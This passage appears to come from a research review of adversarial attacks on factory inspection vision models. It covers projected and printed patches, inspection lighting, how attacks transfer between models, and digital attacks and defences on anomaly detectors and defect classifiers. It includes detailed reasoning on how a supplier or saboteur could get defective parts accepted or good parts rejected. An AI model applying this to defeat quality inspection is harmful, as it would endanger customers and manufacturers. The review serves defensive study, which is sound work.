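| NAP, Faster R-CNN | Potted plant | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| NAP, Faster R-CNN | Cup | 1.00 | 0 | 0.74 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the projector. The program tuned each projected patch to one object in one position under one light, while the printed patches came from general-purpose settings, so better colour explains only part of the projector's advantage. The tuning can also be narrow. For the cup in the last row, a second lens slightly to one side recovered most of the detector's confidence.

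Biton and colleagues then projected patches onto the model car in 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle. The median drop in confidence was 12.67% at 100 lux, 10.56% at 200 and 8.86% at 400, but this trend could not be distinguished from chance. The range tested was narrow and inspection lamps are often much brighter, so the result does not show that projected patches withstand brighter light. Distance had the clearest effect, with median drops of 0.65% at half a metre, 15.91% at one metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the strongest results came at the edge of its working range.

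The projected patch's effect also depended on surface colour. The patch reduced the detector's confidence by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on a green cup, 46% on an orange one and 45% on a blue one. A coloured surface absorbs part of the projected light, just as coloured ink absorbs part of a lamp's light.

Projection also made the attack easier to notice. The total change to the picture, measured by its L2 norm, was about four times as large as with a printed sticker. The method needs a clear line of sight and a stationary object, which rules out a moving conveyor. A saboteur would also have to hide a projector inside the station. An engineer with access to a stopped line could use projection to search quickly for weaknesses before printing anything.

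### A claim about factory scenes

The research does not support two claims in a trade article by Amos (2025), *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*: that a system called MAGIC can fool detectors "in real factory scenes", and that environmental factors cut patch success by up to 64% in field tests.

In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) used three language-model agents to create and place patches in traffic scenes. One agent writes prompts for an image generator, another chooses where to put the resulting patch, and the third checks the result and requests changes. The patches are meant to make a detector report a stop sign where a person would see abstract art. On six pictures from car-mounted cameras, they succeeded 79% to 91% of the time, averaged over three detectors. Raising the confidence required for a detection from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the success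 rate for one of these pictures from 81% to 59%.

Xing and colleagues ran their physical tests at a bus stop, on roads and in a parking area. Their paper shows individual successes but gives no physical success rate. They state that their work is limited to traffic and does not cover varied weather, night or noisy cameras. On an inspection line, the closest equivalent to their attack would be a false defect on a good part, not a hidden scratch.

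The 64% almost certainly comes from the Graz study, whose abstract mentions "up to a 64% discrepancy in patch performance". It is the difference between the mAP of 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in software, divided by 0.40. The figure comes from one indoor scene and does not measure a fall in success rate.

### Inspection lighting and ink

Smooth metal and glossy plastic reflect light mainly in one direction, like a mirror, while paper and matte ink scatter it in all directions. Inspection lighting uses this difference to reveal scratches, and it also changes how a printed pattern looks.

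| Lighting | How it works | Effect on a printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-field | The surface reflects the lamp into the lens, so smooth areas look bright and scratches dark | On bare metal, a matte label looks dark beside the shining surface. On glossy plastic, glare washes out the colours |
| Dark-field | Light arrives at a low angle and misses the lens unless a scratch or edge scatters it | A matte label looks bright against dark metal and may overexpose. On a circuit board, matte colours show well but solder edges also shine |
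| Coaxial | A half-mirror sends light along the lens axis, so flat surfaces facing the camera look bright | A glossy label facing the camera produces strong glare. On a circuit board, flat metal pads outshine a matte label |
| Narrow-band | The lamp gives out one colour, often with a matching filter and a monochrome camera | Colours become greys. Red light darkens a green circuit board, so pale parts of a label stand out |
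| Multi-angle | Lamps fire in turn from different directions, and software calculates the surface's slope from the pictures | A flat matte print largely disappears from the slope image, but gloss can cause errors in it |

Bright-field light on polished metal can leave a paper label with very little contrast. Suppose the metal sends ten times as much light into the lens as white paper does, and the exposure puts the metal at level 200 out of 255. If the sensor's output is proportional to the light, white paper is at level 20, and the whole pattern has to fit between 0 and 20. Translucent ink printed directly on the metal would keep more contrast, because the light passes through the ink and reflects off the metal back through it. Under dark-field light, the same ink could look almost black.

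With multi-angle lighting, the brightness of a matte point is its reflectance multiplied by a factor that depends on its slope and the lamp's direction. If this factor is 0.9 for one lamp and 0.6 for another, a pale cell of the printed patch with a reflectance of 0.8 has brightnesses of 0.72 and 0.48, and a dark cell with a reflectance of 0.2 has brightnesses of 0.18 and 0.12. The ratio is 1.5 for both cells, so the software calculates the same slope for each and the pattern does not appear in the slope image. An attacker would need raised ink or embossing to affect a model that receives only this image.

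### Two inks under red light

A monochrome camera with narrow-band light removes most colour information. The values below are invented but typical of yellow and magenta ink, which both reflect red light well:

| Ink | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 210 | 195 | 20 |
| Magenta | 205 | 35 | 100 |
| Difference | 5 | 160 | 80 |

Under white light, a colour camera records the difference between yellow and magenta inks in all three colour channels, and the inks are 179 levels apart. Under red light, a monochrome camera records 210 for yellow and 205 for magenta. A pattern made of these two inks therefore becomes an almost uniform grey, and noise could hide the remaining difference.

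An attacker who knows the lamp's colour can choose other inks. Cyan absorbs red light and might appear at a grey level of about 20, and black on white paper works under any visible colour. The patch then has one value per pixel instead of three, which reduces the attacker's options. But the attacker only has to print the right shades of grey and no longer needs to match hues or predict the white balance. Red light therefore mainly hinders patches computed for colour pictures, although changing the light from part to part could serve as a defence.

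### Prints on metal and curved parts

None of these studies tested an adversarial print on bare metal or on a curved manufactured part, and there may be no published test of either. Most of the prints were on paper or cloth. Braunegg and colleagues used a matte photo paper setting. *DOEPatch* (2023) describes a patch printed on a white cotton T-shirt, where some colours did not print accurately.

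Shrestha and colleagues came closest to testing a metal part when they put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, but their result was inconclusive. Such models are usually painted, so the result is also weak evidence about bare steel. The nearest curved object tested was a coffee mug, which Eykholt and colleagues attacked under ordinary light in 2017.

Curved, shiny parts add a difficulty that neither test covers. A lamp produces a bright line of glare along a polished cylinder or a glossy label wrapped around one. When the part turns in front of a fixed camera, the line stays in place while the label moves beneath it, so the glare hides different cells in each frame. An attacker could simulate this by blanking out a random strip during optimisation, but would need to know the label's finish and the lamp's position to match the glare's width and brightness.

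## Tests of whether a patch fools models it was not made for

Most patches in the tests of viewpoint, light and printing were computed with full knowledge of the model under attack. An attacker outside the factory rarely has the inspection model, so they must compute a patch against other models and hope it also works on the factory's. This is called transfer, and it is common between models that do the same task and learned from similar pictures. Few researchers have tested it with printed patches, and there may be no published test of transfer between two inspection models.

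### Why attacks transfer

Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar functions, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) gives this explanation and concludes that transfer depends mainly on how similar the models or their training data are. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weakness comes from the data, because photographs contain faint patterns that help predict a class but mean nothing to a person. In their view, networks of any design learn some of these patterns, and an attacker can imitate them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) presents this as a suggestion and says the reasons for transfer are unknown.

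Gradients give a rough measure of how well an attack should transfer. If g_a and g_b are two models' gradients for the same picture, their cosine similarity is:

S = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

S, the cosine similarity between the gradients of models a and b, is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A small step along model a's gradient moves model b's score S times as far as an equally long step along b's own gradient, so at S = 0.2 it has a fifth of the effect. A printed patch is a large change, so S is only a guide to how well a patch made for model a will work on model b.

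An attacker can raise the similarity by averaging the gradients of several models used to compute the patch (the source models). Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to each other. One source model then has a similarity of 0.20 with an unseen model. Averaging four source models raises this to 0.32 because their individual parts partly cancel, but adding more models cannot raise it above 0.45. If the source models are near copies of each other, their individual parts barely cancel and the gain is much smaller.

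Untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones, which rarely make another model give the attacker's chosen answer. This hinders an attacker who needs the answer "good" from a model that sorts defects into many types. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that it is nearly impossible to tell in advance whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model.

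### The toaster patch on unseen models

In 2017, Brown and colleagues computed a toaster patch against four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on a fifth, using the same digital procedure as in their white-box tests. The five networks included VGG16 and VGG19, which are close relatives. They did not report which network they held out. If it was one of the VGG networks, training on the other would have made transfer easier.

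"Adversarial Patch" reports that a patch must be significantly larger to work reliably on an unseen model than in a white-box attack. However, the white-box attack it uses as an example changed one pixel of a tiny picture and only had to cause a wrong answer of any kind. The paper's own patch had to produce the answer "toaster" in any scene, so attacking an unseen model explains only part of the difference in size.

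Brown and colleagues' trial with Demitasse, a phone app running an unknown model, is a closer comparison. They used a printed sticker computed against all five networks, made in the same way as the one that had caused VGG16 to classify a banana as a toaster. The sticker had some effect on the app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the VGG16 photograph. They suggest that it did worse than in their digital tests because they had not optimised it for printing. That cannot fully explain the need for a larger sticker, since VGG16 also received a photograph of a print.

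An attacker who can see a few of the target's outputs may do much better. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) weighted the source models and adjusted the weights using the target's outputs. They fooled Google's Cloud Vision service on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The attack was digital and untargeted, but making that few queries is practical with physical parts.

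### A camouflaged model car

The best 2026 evidence from a printed pattern comes from *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a pattern that covers a whole car. The researchers optimised it in a driving simulator against four object detectors at once (YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet). They chose these four from a larger pool by looking for the least similar gradients, and tested the pattern on the rest. They then printed it on matte film and put it on a 1:18 scale model car. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%.

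| Detectors | Simulation | Printed, on the model car | Simulation, without the feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four source models | 76.81% | 65.71% | 57.91% |
| Unseen convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 68.75% |
| Unseen vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 64.93% |

The pattern worked slightly better on the unseen detectors than on those used to make it. The groups contain different detectors, and some of those used to make the pattern may be harder to attack, so this result does not mean that unseen models are easier to fool in general. Printing reduced success by 9 to 11 percentage points in all three groups, so it weakened the attack about as much on unseen models as on known ones.

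The last column shows the effect of removing the part of the objective that flattens features in the detectors' middle layers. Liu and colleagues included this part because different networks tend to share such features, so disturbing them should help transfer. Removing it reduced success by 13 to 15 points on unseen detectors and by 19 points on the source models. It therefore strengthened the attack in general, and these figures do not show a special benefit for transfer.

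The choice of source models had a clearer effect. Patches made using two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than patches made using dissimilar pairs. Success rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of source models from two to four, but adding a fifth made almost no difference.

Gradients from dissimilar models also often point in opposite directions for the same part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the pattern into small squares and balanced the models' gradients within each square. The division raised the success rate on unseen convolutional networks from 70.95% to 82.08%. A small patch would probably succeed less often, because a label has much less area than a car and so less room for a pattern that fools several models at once.

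Patterns transferred less well to a different task. Liu and colleagues tested them on models that outline objects pixel by pixel, measuring how well the outline overlapped the real car. A pattern made against two object detectors reduced the overlap from 84% to 80% for one such model, SAN, and from 85% to 55% for another, MaskFormer. When they replaced one of the detectors with a third outlining model, the overlap fell to 63% for SAN and 27% for MaskFormer, although neither was used to make the pattern. An attacker therefore gains a lot from making the pattern against at least one model that does the same job as the target.

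### Patches for hiding people

Yan and colleagues tested smaller patches, worn by people, on eight detectors: Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO. They computed a patch for each detector and pasted it into pictures for all eight. They scored the results by mAP, counting each detector's own output on the clean pictures as 100%. On one set of pictures, the patches cut average mAP to 10% on the detectors they were made for and to 16% on the others. On a second set, the averages were 4% and 11%.

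These averages suggest that the patches lost little in transfer, but individual pairs varied widely. For YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, the mAP on the first set was 1.15% in one direction and 44.25% in the other. The paper's table and text conflict on which detector was the source and which the target, so it is unclear in which direction the patch worked better. Yan and colleagues also give no result for a plain patch, which would also have covered part of each person. They do not identify an unseen target model in their printed trials, so those trials add no evidence about transfer.

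Liang and colleagues compared six detectors with five small vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and answer in text. They computed a separate patch for each model and pasted it into pictures for that model alone, so they did not test whether a patch fools other models. To exclude failures caused by covering the person, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch. The patches succeeded in 18.2% to 78.3% of these pictures for the detectors and 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models.

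Liang and colleagues found that their patches for detectors contained fine patterns, while those for vision-language models contained shapes resembling text. The two kinds of model may therefore have different weaknesses, which would make it harder for a patch to transfer between them. They left black-box tests to future work.

Liang and colleagues' data include an accidental test of transfer. In 41 of the test photographs, people wear shirts with adversarial patterns that other researchers had made for older detectors. All eleven models found the person in at least 39 of the 41 pictures. Liang and colleagues did not run the older detectors on these pictures, so the shirts may not have fooled those detectors either. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an old printed patch will work on a new model.

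In earlier tests, printed attacks also lost much of their effect on models they were not made for. The stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed for YOLO v2 worked much less often against Faster R-CNN, and the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars rarely worked.

### Shared pretrained networks

Few companies have enough pictures to train a large network from scratch. Most start from a public network, called a backbone, that has already learned general visual features from millions of photographs. An attacker can download the same backbone. Companies then either retrain all of it on their own pictures (full fine-tuning) or leave it unchanged and train only a small final part.

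Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and compared about 20,000 pairs of source and target models that shared a backbone. They also tried an attack that uses the backbone alone, with no knowledge of the final classifier or its training pictures. It changes a picture x into x′ so as to maximise:

1 − cos( B(x′), B(x) )

B(x) is the list of features the backbone computes for the picture. The attack pushes these features as far as possible from their original direction, on the assumption that any classifier built on the backbone will then give a wrong answer.

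This simple attack came close to white-box performance and usually beat attacks computed on a complete substitute classifier. It also beat a query-based attack, but that attack was limited to 10 queries per picture, and such methods often use thousands. Full fine-tuning made attacks from substitute classifiers much less effective, but Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack remained effective. All of these tests made faint digital changes across entire everyday photographs, so they show that a shared backbone is a weakness but not that a printed patch can exploit it.

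### What this implies for inspection models

No published experiment appears to test whether an attack made for one defect classifier or anomaly detector fools another. Rožanec and colleagues, for example, tested combinations of attacks and defences on classifiers for Philips products, but not whether an attack on one model worked on another. The rest of this section is therefore inference from other fields.

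A classifier trained only on a factory's own pictures should be hard for an outsider to fool. The closest comparison may be image forensics, where networks detect faint traces of editing instead of recognising objects. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* that most attacks on such networks did not transfer when the attacker's model had different training data or a different architecture.

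A supplier is in a better position than an outsider because they have the same parts, including scratched ones, and could photograph them and train several substitute classifiers for the same task. They may also learn which parts the factory rejects. If each of ten label designs had an independent 20% chance of working on the factory's model, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The supplier could find out which one gets through by putting each design on a few scratched parts, so a low rate of transfer offers little protection against someone who can try repeatedly. The factory could notice such trials if staff examine rejected parts with unfamiliar labels.

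An attacker has even less to guess about an anomaly detector built on a public network. PatchCore takes its features from the middle layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues did not adapt this network to factory pictures, so only the memory bank is specific to the factory. Anyone who knows which network the factory uses could photograph good parts of the same type and build a similar memory bank, though differences in lighting, cropping and camera would make it less accurate.

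The backbone attack pushes a part's features away from those of a normal part, which raises the anomaly score. This would help a saboteur who wants good parts rejected, but it would work against a dishonest supplier who wants a scratched part accepted. The supplier would have to pull the part's features towards those in the substitute memory bank. A label beside the scratch has little influence on PatchCore's features at the scratch itself, even if the attacker knows the network.

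Newer detectors may lose some of this protection. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector that uses DINOv2, a public vision transformer, to compare a part's features with those of only one to eight good parts. A vision transformer combines information from the whole image, so a label could in principle change the features at a scratch some distance away.

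Their digital attack severely disrupted the detector's scores, but it did not test transfer between detectors. They computed it on a small substitute network that predicts each feature's distance from the memory bank, but they trained that network on distances measured with the real memory bank. To test what an outsider could do, one could train the network on distances from a memory bank built from separately photographed parts instead. A manufacturer could run that test on its own line and compare the result with a full white-box attack to see how much protection it gets from keeping the model secret.

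## Digital attacks on defect classifiers and anomaly detectors

Researchers have fooled many inspection models on pictures of manufactured parts, including the few-shot detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked. Almost all of these attacks changed every pixel of an image file by a few levels out of 255, and none of the studies printed a pattern. These attacks show how easily a small, well-chosen change can reverse an inspection model's output. Whether a printed label could do the same depends largely on how much it affects the model's response to the defect.

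### MVTec AD and the AUC

Most tests of anomaly detectors use MVTec AD, a public set of inspection images released in 2019. It covers five textures, such as leather and wood, and ten objects, such as screws, pills and toothbrushes. Detectors train only on images without defects, and the test images contain more than 70 types of defect.

The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. If you pick one defective part and one good part at random, the AUC is the chance that the detector gives the defective part the higher anomaly score:

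AUC = (pairs in which the defective part scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

An AUC of 1 means that every defective part scores above every good one, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 0 means that the ranking is perfectly reversed. The published attacks usually alter both kinds of part, raising the scores of good parts and lowering those of defective ones. Some invented scores show why this matters. The detector rejects any part that scores above 0.55, and the attack can move a score by 0.3:

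| Parts attacked | Defective parts' scores | Good parts' scores | AUC | Defective parts accepted | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Defective only | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Both | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A supplier who wants defective parts accepted has no reason to alter the good ones. If only the defective parts are altered, the AUC in this example falls only to 0.5, yet every defective part is accepted. The AUC therefore does not measure how many defective parts would pass, because that depends on the threshold. If the AUC is exactly 0, however, the detector either accepts every defective part or rejects every good one, whatever the threshold.

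### Faint changes to anomaly detectors

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked five leading detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard digital attack. It repeats this step:

x ← P( x + α · sign( y · ∇A(x) ) )

A(x) is the anomaly score of picture x, and ∇A(x) is its gradient. The label y is +1 for a good part and −1 for a defective one, so the attack raises the score of good parts and lowers the score of defective ones. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value moves by the same small amount α. P then brings any value that has moved too far from the original back within a set limit. Cao and colleagues set this limit at 2/255, so no value could change by more than 2 levels, or 0.8% of full brightness.

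On the toothbrush pictures, the five detectors had AUCs between 0.853 and 1 before the attack and 0 under it. On VisA, a benchmark of 12 objects that includes four types of circuit board, no average AUC exceeded 0.007 under attack.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in newer detectors and in PatchCore, which compares a part's features with a memory bank of features from good parts. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, used the same limit of 2/255. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, raised it to 8/255, or 3.1% of full brightness, as did Khan and Krawczyk for their few-shot detector. Each team also proposed a detector or defence of its own. The table gives average AUCs over the 15 categories of MVTec AD:

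| Detector | Tested by | Limit | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| FastFlow | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.985 | 0.023 |
| PatchCore | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.991 | 0.072 |
| PatchCore | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.991 | 0.039 |
| Few-shot detector, 4 good parts | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 0.975 | 0.258 |
| AdvRAD, built to resist attacks | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.939 | 0.811 |
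| COBRA, built to resist attacks | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| PatchGuard, built to resist attacks | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| Few-shot detector with a defence | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.762 |

High accuracy on clean pictures did not protect detectors from attack. Of the five detectors that Cao and colleagues tested, CFA performed best on clean pictures, but under attack it rated the sound part as more anomalous than the defective one in almost every pair. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 2/255 to 8/255 had little further effect on PatchCore, because 2/255 had already reversed most of its ranking.

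The few-shot detector's score of 0.258 looks better than PatchCore's, but it may only reflect a weaker attack. Khan and Krawczyk used 20 steps, compared with 1,000 in the PatchCore tests, and computed gradients on a substitute network that approximates the detector. Their attack also shifted the average score over whole regions of the image, whereas the detector's output depends on the highest 1% of local scores, about 10 out of 1,024.

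### How far the resistant detectors held up

AdvRAD uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures, in this case pictures of good parts. The detector adds noise n to the picture x, asks the network for an estimate n̂ of that noise, and subtracts the estimate:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

reconstruction = ( noisy picture − √(1 − a) · n̂ ) / √a

The constant a sets how much of the original remains. Substituting one line into the other gives:

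reconstruction − x = √((1 − a)/a) · (n − n̂)

The anomaly score measures the difference between the picture and its reconstruction, and it depends on how accurately the network estimates the noise. On a good part, the estimate is close. At a scratch, the network removes some of the scratch along with the noise, so the difference is large. The added noise also masks the attacker's faint changes, which makes the estimate hard to manipulate.

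Cao and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of cleaning the picture with a diffusion model before passing it to CFA. This could not remove the attack without also removing the defect. On the toothbrush pictures, light cleaning gave an AUC of 0.936 without an attack but only 0.322 with one. The best AUC under attack was 0.506, about the same as guessing. Heavy cleaning erased the defects, and the AUC on unattacked pictures fell to 0.364.

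Under attack, AdvRAD's AUC averaged 0.811 but varied widely between products. It was 0.958 on toothbrushes but 0.389 on cables and 0.390 on pills, both worse than guessing. COBRA did better on cables, at 0.748, but much worse on screws, at 0.364 compared with 0.876 for AdvRAD. These comparisons are rough because the two teams' attacks were not identical. Still, a factory that makes only screws should judge a detector by its result on screws rather than its average.

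The results also depend on the strength of the attack. AdvRAD's noise is random, so an attacker gets a better gradient estimate by averaging over many draws of it, just as EOT averages over many views of a printed patch. This stronger attack lowered AdvRAD's average score on VisA from 0.813 to 0.739.

PatchGuard and COBRA rely on adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures. An anomaly detector learns only from pictures of good parts, so ordinary adversarial training includes no disguised defects. Both methods therefore create artificial defects by distorting pictures of good parts. PatchGuard distorts a rectangle on the product, 5% to 30% of the picture's width and height, and trains the detector to find it even after an attack. When Mirzaei and colleagues left the artificial defects out of COBRA, its AUC under attack fell from 0.751 to 0.108.

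This PatchGuard is named after the small squares into which a vision transformer divides a picture, and was not designed for adversarial patches. An unrelated defence that does deal with adversarial patches has the same name, so anyone comparing results needs to check which one a paper refers to.

PatchGuard's resistance to attack made it less accurate on clean pictures. It ranked about 12% of clean pairs wrongly, compared with about 1% for PatchCore. A manufacturer would face these extra errors on every shift, even if nobody attacked the line. Khan and Krawczyk avoided most of this loss by leaving the pretrained network unchanged. They score eight slightly shifted copies of each picture, take the median, and use a small extra network to pull altered features back towards normal ones. Clean accuracy on MVTec AD did not fall. But when the attacker took the whole defence into account, the AUC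 under attack dropped from 0.762 to 0.671, and on MPDD, a set of metal parts, it was only 0.554.

Some published figures deserve caution. Mirzaei and colleagues report an AUC of 0.607 for COBRA on clean carpet images and 0.849 on attacked ones, although an effective attack should lower the figure. Khan and Krawczyk reran PatchGuard and got 0.927 on clean images and 0.683 under attack, compared with the original 0.881 and 0.711. Differences of a few points between resistant detectors therefore mean little. The collapse of undefended detectors is much too large for such discrepancies to explain, and several teams have reproduced it.

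### Defect classifiers

Researchers have published less about attacks on defect classifiers, and the results are harder to compare. Rožanec and colleagues report on a testbed from STAR, an EU research project, that used pictures of a soother part made by Philips. Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of car air vents, also supplied pictures, but the published figures are for the soother.

The team ran four digital attacks on a convolutional network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error, and PGD takes many smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and NewtonFool gradually lowers the model's confidence in its original prediction. The classifier was 93% to 98% accurate on clean images. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool each cut accuracy to below 30%, while NewtonFool cut it only to 84%. The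 paper does not give the size of the changes or separate false accepts from false rejects, so the results do not show how many defective soothers would have reached customers.

Three simple defences (JPEG compression, smoothing the picture and reducing its number of colour levels) restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool but failed against FGSM and PGD. Adversarial training was the only defence that worked across the attacks. DeepFool's changes were evidently slight enough for ordinary image processing to remove, and printing and rephotographing a pattern usually alters it more than JPEG compression does.

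*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou et al., 2022) describes related tests on two other Philips products. One set contained 592 images of decorative shaver parts, split roughly equally among good parts, parts with flow lines and parts with other marks. The other contained 3,564 images of printed logos, 2,700 of them good. On the factory's logo line, the printer triggers a camera, and a reflective box keeps the light constant. The paper assumes that the attacker breaks into the camera or the servers and does not touch the products.

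The study covers ten attacks and presents most of the results as charts. When logos were sorted into good, double and interrupted prints, PGD and a closely related attack did the most damage, while some others had almost no effect. On the shaver parts, one FGSM attack barely changed the picture's appearance but greatly reduced accuracy. Square Attack, which tries out changes in square blocks without using gradients, visibly spoiled the picture but reduced accuracy only slightly. A conspicuous change, including a label with an arbitrary bold pattern, is therefore not necessarily effective.

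The order of processing and attack also matters. Anastasiou and colleagues attacked the logo pictures after processing them with Otsu's method, which picks a brightness threshold to separate a print from its background. If software turns every pixel pure black or white, an earlier change of 2 brightness levels disappears unless the pixel was already close to the threshold, but a dark printed shape survives completely. Attacking the processed picture therefore gives a digital attacker an advantage that someone altering the product would not have, although the processing does little to stop a strong printed pattern.

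Ghosh and colleagues used FGSM to attack a small network that sorts pictures of circuit-board components, such as capacitors and resistors, into 20 classes. They then defended it by training it on the attacked pictures and adding a filter that discards suspicious ones. Their charts show high accuracy for most classes, but they cover only the defended network on pictures that passed the filter, so they don't show how far the attack lowered the original network's accuracy. Naming a component is also a different task from finding a fault in it, and a manufacturer would still have to decide what to do with a board whose picture the filter discards.

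### Steel surfaces

*Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* reports a test of a detector on four kinds of surface defect: scratches, inclusions, crazing (a network of fine cracks) and rolled-in scale. Without an attack, the detector's mean average precision was 0.88 for scratches, 0.85 for inclusions and 0.81 for crazing. Its performance fell as the changes to the pixels grew. The paper also describes hiding changes in the alpha channel, the part of some image files that stores transparency. Many models ignore this channel but image viewers use it, so a person and a model can receive different pictures from the same file. A printed patch cannot use this method, because a camera photographing a steel sheet does not record transparency.

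Steel classifiers can also fail without an attacker. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a network on NEU-DET, a public set of steel pictures with six types of defect, and it classified 99.26% of its test pictures correctly. A mild combination of artificial image degradations lowered this to 87.78%, and stronger combinations lowered it to below 40%. Low accuracy on altered pictures is therefore weak evidence that the attack's design caused the errors, unless the researchers also test ordinary noise or blur of the same size. This comparison is much less important for changes as faint as 2/255, since random noise that slight would rarely affect the classification.

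The system's decision rules create a more specific weakness. When the top class scores at least 0.90 and leads the next class by at least 0.10, the system acts on the type of defect, accepting scratches as minor and rejecting rolled-in scale as severe. It sends all other pictures to a person. NEU-DET has no class for good steel, but an attacker could get a severe defect accepted by making the model label rolled-in scale as a scratch with a score above 0.90. This would be difficult, because the system settled only 33 of its 270 test pictures without sending them to a person. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya did not test the system against an attack.

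### What a label could reproduce

A printed label cannot reproduce these faint changes, because printing errors are far larger than 2 or 8 levels and a label cannot cover the whole picture. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) lists as one reason researchers turned to patches that earlier attacks were impractical in the physical world.

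There is a good argument that the digital results still matter, because the same gradient can be used to change every pixel slightly or a few pixels strongly. If all pixels had equal influence and the model responded in proportion to each change, a label covering 5% of the picture would need to change its pixel values by 40 levels to match an attack of 2/255, which is well within a printer's range. Matching 8/255 would take 160 levels, which is possible only for values that start near one end of the scale. A label covering 1% of the picture would need 200 levels to match the 2/255 attack and could not match the 8/255 attack.

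However, some pixels have more influence than others. The argument from gradients is reasonably strong for classifiers that average evidence from the whole picture, but it is weaker for PatchCore, where a label has little effect on the score at a scratch beside it. The digital attacks could change the pixels of the scratch, but a label that leaves the scratch uncovered cannot. PatchCore's drop to 0.072 is therefore weak evidence on whether a label could get a scratched part accepted. It is more relevant to false rejects, which a label can cause just by looking unusual.

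The defences do not carry over simply either. Cao and colleagues added a mathematical guarantee to AdvRAD and evaluated it for changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.2, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 256 by 256 pixel image, a label that changes 5% of the values by 40 levels each has a norm of about 15.6, 78 times that limit. The added noise that masks a change of 2 levels may leave a pattern this strong largely intact. If the diffusion model then fails to reconstruct the label, the anomaly score rises, which again helps a saboteur and hinders a dishonest supplier.

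*Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) argues that a defence can find adversarial patches because they are outliers among normal pictures. *AutoDetect* (2025) gives reason to doubt that industrial anomaly detectors will find them. It tested PatchCore, CFA and two other detectors on everyday photographs containing patches. All four performed poorly, and PatchCore did no better than guessing. But everyday photographs vary so much that a patch is one unfamiliar thing among many. A patch should be much easier to notice on an inspection line, where every picture shows the same part against the same background.

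A direct test could begin without a printer. An engineer could take images of defective parts that the model rejects, paste a computed label beside each defect without covering it, and count how many parts the model accepts at its normal threshold. A plain label of the same size and a random pattern would serve as controls. None of the attack studies on inspection images described here reports such a test, although it would use the same gradients and public datasets.

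## Physical attacks in factories and shops, and the record from working systems

Printed attacks on factory equipment are rare in the research literature. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 physical attacks covering twelve vision tasks, from recognising faces to finding vehicles, but industrial inspection is not among them. The experiments closest to a production line attacked a robot arm that picks up cards and two online services that recognise packaged goods, and none of these systems was looking for defects.

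### A robot arm that gripped a hand

*Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a UR10e, an industrial arm built to work close to people. A person holds out a card, a camera on the gripper films it, and a YOLO v3 detector trained on cards locates the card's centre. The arm follows the card while it moves, and the gripper closes once the position has stayed the same for two seconds.

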